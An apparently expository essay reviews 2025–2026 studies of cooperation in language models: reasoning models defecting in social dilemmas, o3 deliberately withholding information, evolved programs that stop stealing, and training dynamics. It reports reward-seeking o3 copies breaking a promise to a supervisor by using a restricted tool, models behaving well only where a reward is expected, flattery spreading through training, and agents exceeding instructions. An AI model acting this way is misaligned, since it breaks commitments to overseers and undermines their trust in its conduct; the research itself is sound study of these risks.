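Developers have made language models much better at hard problems by training them to write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested how such reasoning affects cooperation. In their main game, similar to the one Rand, Greene and Nowak gave to people in a hurry, four players can put money into a shared pot. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 of 100 when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest".

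Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials in which each model cooperated:

| Models (ordinary / reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Shared pot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 (OpenAI) | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking (Google) | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
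| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google cooperated far less than their ordinary ones. But DeepSeek's ordinary model rarely cooperated, and Claude cooperated almost as often with reasoning as without it. Claude's results suggest that thinking clearly about these games does not inevitably lead to defection.

Li and Shirado also used the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has no say. This comes closer to a power gap, since the second player can neither punish nor repay the first. Reasoning reduced giving in all four model families, including Claude's. The ordinary models gave away between 41 and 50 percent on average, while the reasoning models still gave between 28 and 42 percent.

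When groups of four played the shared-pot game for ten rounds, all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. As in Darwin's tribes of brave and cowardly people, individuals did better by contributing less, but groups of such individuals did worse. However, the models were told only that future interactions were uncertain, which gave them less reason to cooperate than the people in Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos's experiment, who knew that another round was likely.

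In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a 15-round game. The copies could join a group that allowed fines and rewards or one that didn't. In each round, a copy received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pot, which grew by 60 percent before the members shared it equally. Copies in the first group received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on fines and rewards. Meta's Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment (18.3), and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2.

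In the same study, however, OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more when it was set to reason more. Its contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the results at high effort varied a lot. This is a fairer test of reasoning than comparing o1 with GPT-4o, because the underlying model is the same. Even so, the copies at high effort averaged 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each would have had if nobody had contributed. Fines are the likely reason, since each one took a token from the punisher and three from the target.

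Two experiments from 2024 had already given mixed results. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had models share resources such as a stock of fish, which recovered only if enough were left in the lake. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, the smaller models kept exhausting the stock despite good intentions. The most capable models did better, perhaps because avoiding a collapse requires foreseeing it. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents pass on their strategies over several generations, keeping the agents that had gathered the most. Generosity grew among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not among those based on GPT-4o, a model of roughly similar ability.

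### Newer models differ by developer

The largest of the 2026 studies, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models differed little in how well they coordinated with a partner and thought ahead. But their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size, its generation or whether it reasoned.

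Some developers' larger models cooperated more than their smaller ones. Anthropic's cheapest models cooperated about 40 percent of the time and its strongest about 70 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time, far more than the small GPT-5 models.

Changes between generations had no consistent direction. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 percent to 56.8 percent, while OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 percent to 1.5 percent. If greater intelligence were the main cause, both series should have moved in the same direction. The fall at OpenAI is less dramatic than it looks, though, because GPT-5.4 was close to the small models' initial figure.

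The last of ten rounds is especially informative because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games through round nine, but in none in round ten. An agent that cooperated only as a means to its own goals would behave as Gemini did.

In *CoopEval* (2026), recent models consistently defected in single-round games, whether or not they reasoned first. This is hard to reconcile with Claude's 57 percent in a final round, where the incentives are much the same, though nine rounds of friendly play may have influenced Claude. Contracts that tied payments to each player's actions were among the most effective ways to restore cooperation, which gives some support to Salib and Goldstein's proposal. Repeating the game was much less effective when the models kept changing partners.

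Recent reasoning models also respond strongly to how others treat them. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 had an average cooperation score of 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. A longer memory can make this reciprocity harder to sustain. According to *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time with a history length of 1 and 25 percent with a length of 80, while Llama 3.3 cooperated every time at both lengths.

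The pattern from 2025 doesn't hold in general. Some strong models cooperate a lot and others hardly at all, and a developer's next model may behave quite differently from its last. None of these studies tested the best models available at the end of 2026.

### Help that costs nothing

A model may defect in a prisoner's dilemma just because it treats defection as the correct answer to a puzzle. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ruled out this explanation by using a task in which helping carried no penalty. Ten copies of a model held different pieces of information, and each needed four particular pieces to finish a task. A copy that sent a piece also kept it, and every copy had instructions to cooperate and maximise the total revenue. With perfect play, a group could finish about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

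Across eight models, general ability had almost no correlation with the number of tasks finished (r = 0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship. A group could also do badly because its members organised their work poorly. To separate the two problems, Yadav and colleagues had software take over one half of the exchange at a time, either asking for information or sending it. The table gives results as a percentage of perfect play:

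| Model | Model does everything | Software makes the requests | Software sends the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 did very well when software sent the information and badly when the model had to decide whether to send it, so it seems to have withheld help. Yadav and colleagues also read the models' private reasoning and found deliberate decisions not to share. The result for o3-mini, a weaker model, is harder to interpret. It answered 95 percent of requests truthfully when acting on its own, but its score fell sharply when software made the requests. It may have withheld help, or there may have been too many requests for it to handle.

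A small bonus for sharing greatly improved the results of the models that had withheld information. Clear instructions about when to ask, send and submit helped more when the problem was poor organisation.

### Programs that evolved not to steal

Language models can't show how cooperation begins, because they are trained on human writing. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) instead started from random bytes. The team includes Agüera y Arcas and Richards, whose optimism about AI draws on the history of symbiosis.

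The simulation had 16,384 programs of 32 bytes each. In every cycle, each program received 24 units of energy and was paired with another program. Every instruction used one unit, and the program with more energy ran faster. A program could reproduce only by writing its own code over its partner's. An efficient program could do this with about 11 units.

One instruction let a program steal energy, but a fifth of what it took was lost. If each theft takes 10 units, a program's net gain from a meeting is:

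| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't steal | 13 | 3 |
| Program steals | 21 | 11 |

These payoffs make each meeting a prisoner's dilemma, with stealing as defection.

Programs that copied themselves emerged from the random bytes, and stealing remained rare even when programs met at random and couldn't remember earlier meetings. Jha and colleagues think programs that stole used up the energy they needed to copy themselves, while programs that didn't steal built up reserves, ran faster and overwrote them. When energy was scarce, programs also began doing simple sums for extra energy. A joint sum that rewarded both partners became more common than a safer one that each could do alone.

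The result depended on the setup. In a version that made stealing easier to evolve, thieves still made up about a fifth of the population on average. When some places had much more energy than others, programs that met at random stayed simple and had little energy, and only those that met their neighbours did well. In a simpler model, thieves took over if energy *after* a meeting decided which program could copy itself, but with the same payoffs, honest programs took over if energy *before* the meeting decided it.

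The simulation is a good counterexample to the idea that cooperation requires memory, reputation or anything like an ape's social life. But "cooperation" here means only not stealing. An honest program still destroys its partner's code when it reproduces, which is closer to killing than to helping. Intelligence can't explain the restraint either, because 32 bytes leave little room for it. The programs stopped stealing because of the simulation's rules about energy and copying.

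### What training rewards

Training also selects among a language model's behaviours. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, an automated grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the Price equation, which biologists use to follow a trait from one generation to the next, also describes this process. For a trait that anyone can see in the answers themselves, the change in its average level after one step of training is

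ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers flatter the user, and one step makes each of these answers 10 percent more likely. The share of flattering answers then rises from 20 to 22 percent. This can happen even if the grader doesn't reward flattery itself, as long as flattering answers tend to score well for some other reason.

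Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small model on arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer. They rewarded only correct answers, and the equation closely tracked changes in the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions. Either cooperation or selfishness could spread through a model in the same way.

A model might also learn to pursue the score itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two versions of each copy on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One version learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each version then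 had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these results:

| | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early copy | 40% | 24% |
| Late copy | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Anyone who saw only the late copy that expected a reward for honesty would have thought it very trustworthy.

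This weakens Boudry and Friederich's argument that an AI would need to be selfish before it had a motive to hide bad traits from its breeders. A model that has only learned to satisfy its grader will behave well where it expects a reward for doing so and may behave badly elsewhere, even if it has no wish to survive or spread.

The finding may not apply to finished products, which do get safety training, or to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect. Differences in training could explain this. In the mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Højmark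 and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make reward-seeking more common, because a model that works out what the grader rewards will score well on many kinds of task.

In 2026, developers disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions. These cases prove that training agents to be helpful doesn't always work, but they don't show how often it fails. Anthropic advises caution even about the failure rates from its own audit of agents in test scenarios, because it was searching for failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models.

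### Inherited and trained cooperation

None of these results cleanly separates the effects of intelligence from those of training. Language models' cooperativeness comes partly from the human writing they learn from and partly from developers training them to be helpful. More capable models usually differ from weaker ones in both what they have learned from that writing and how developers have trained them. If Claude Opus cooperates more than Anthropic's cheaper models, its greater intelligence may be the cause, but so may a better grasp of human norms or more training in good conduct.

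The pessimistic results also don't isolate the effect of intelligence. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward o1 for successful reasoning, so o1 and GPT-4o differ in more than intelligence. For example, o1 may treat a prisoner's dilemma as another problem with a correct answer.

The two influences can also compound each other. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern in reinforcement learning that depends on what the model is like when training begins. Two companies could therefore get different results from the same rewards.

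Models are also trained on text about these games. Many textbooks explain that a rational player defects in a single prisoner's dilemma, and many others praise cooperation when the players will meet again. Li and Shirado didn't tell their models how many rounds they would play, partly to keep them from relying on such material. As far as anyone knows, the points are worth nothing to a model, so giving them away may not be a sacrifice. The model's choice could reflect training text about good behaviour, or a prediction of what the test will reward.

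### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers could vary these influences separately. They could train models at four levels of capability on either ordinary text or text with as much as possible about fairness, cooperation and game theory removed. They would then reward half the models only for their own success, and the other half for helping others as well. Repeating each combination five times, for a total of 80 models (4 × 2 × 2 × 5), would show how much the results vary by chance.

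The tests should use unfamiliar tasks and include some partners that are much weaker than the model and unable to reward or punish it. Researchers could use Yadav and colleagues' method to tell whether a model that fails to cooperate is unwilling or unable, and Højmark and colleagues' method to tell whether a model helps only when it believes its grader wants it to.

The most informative models would be those trained on the filtered text and rewarded only for their own success. If they helped powerless partners more as they became more capable, that would be good evidence that intelligence itself tends toward cooperation. If only models trained on ordinary text did this, they probably learned it from people, and greater intelligence helped them learn it better. If only models rewarded for helping did this, the developers' choice of rewards would mostly explain it. Models that helped only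 partners able to return the help might simply have become better at recognising when helping benefits them.

Examples of cooperation would be hard to filter out of the training text. Even a chemistry textbook shows someone taking the trouble to explain things to strangers, and removing too much would make the models less capable. Agents could be trained in simulated worlds without human writing, but the designers would have to decide when helping benefits the helper, much as the energy rules determined this for Jha and colleagues' programs.
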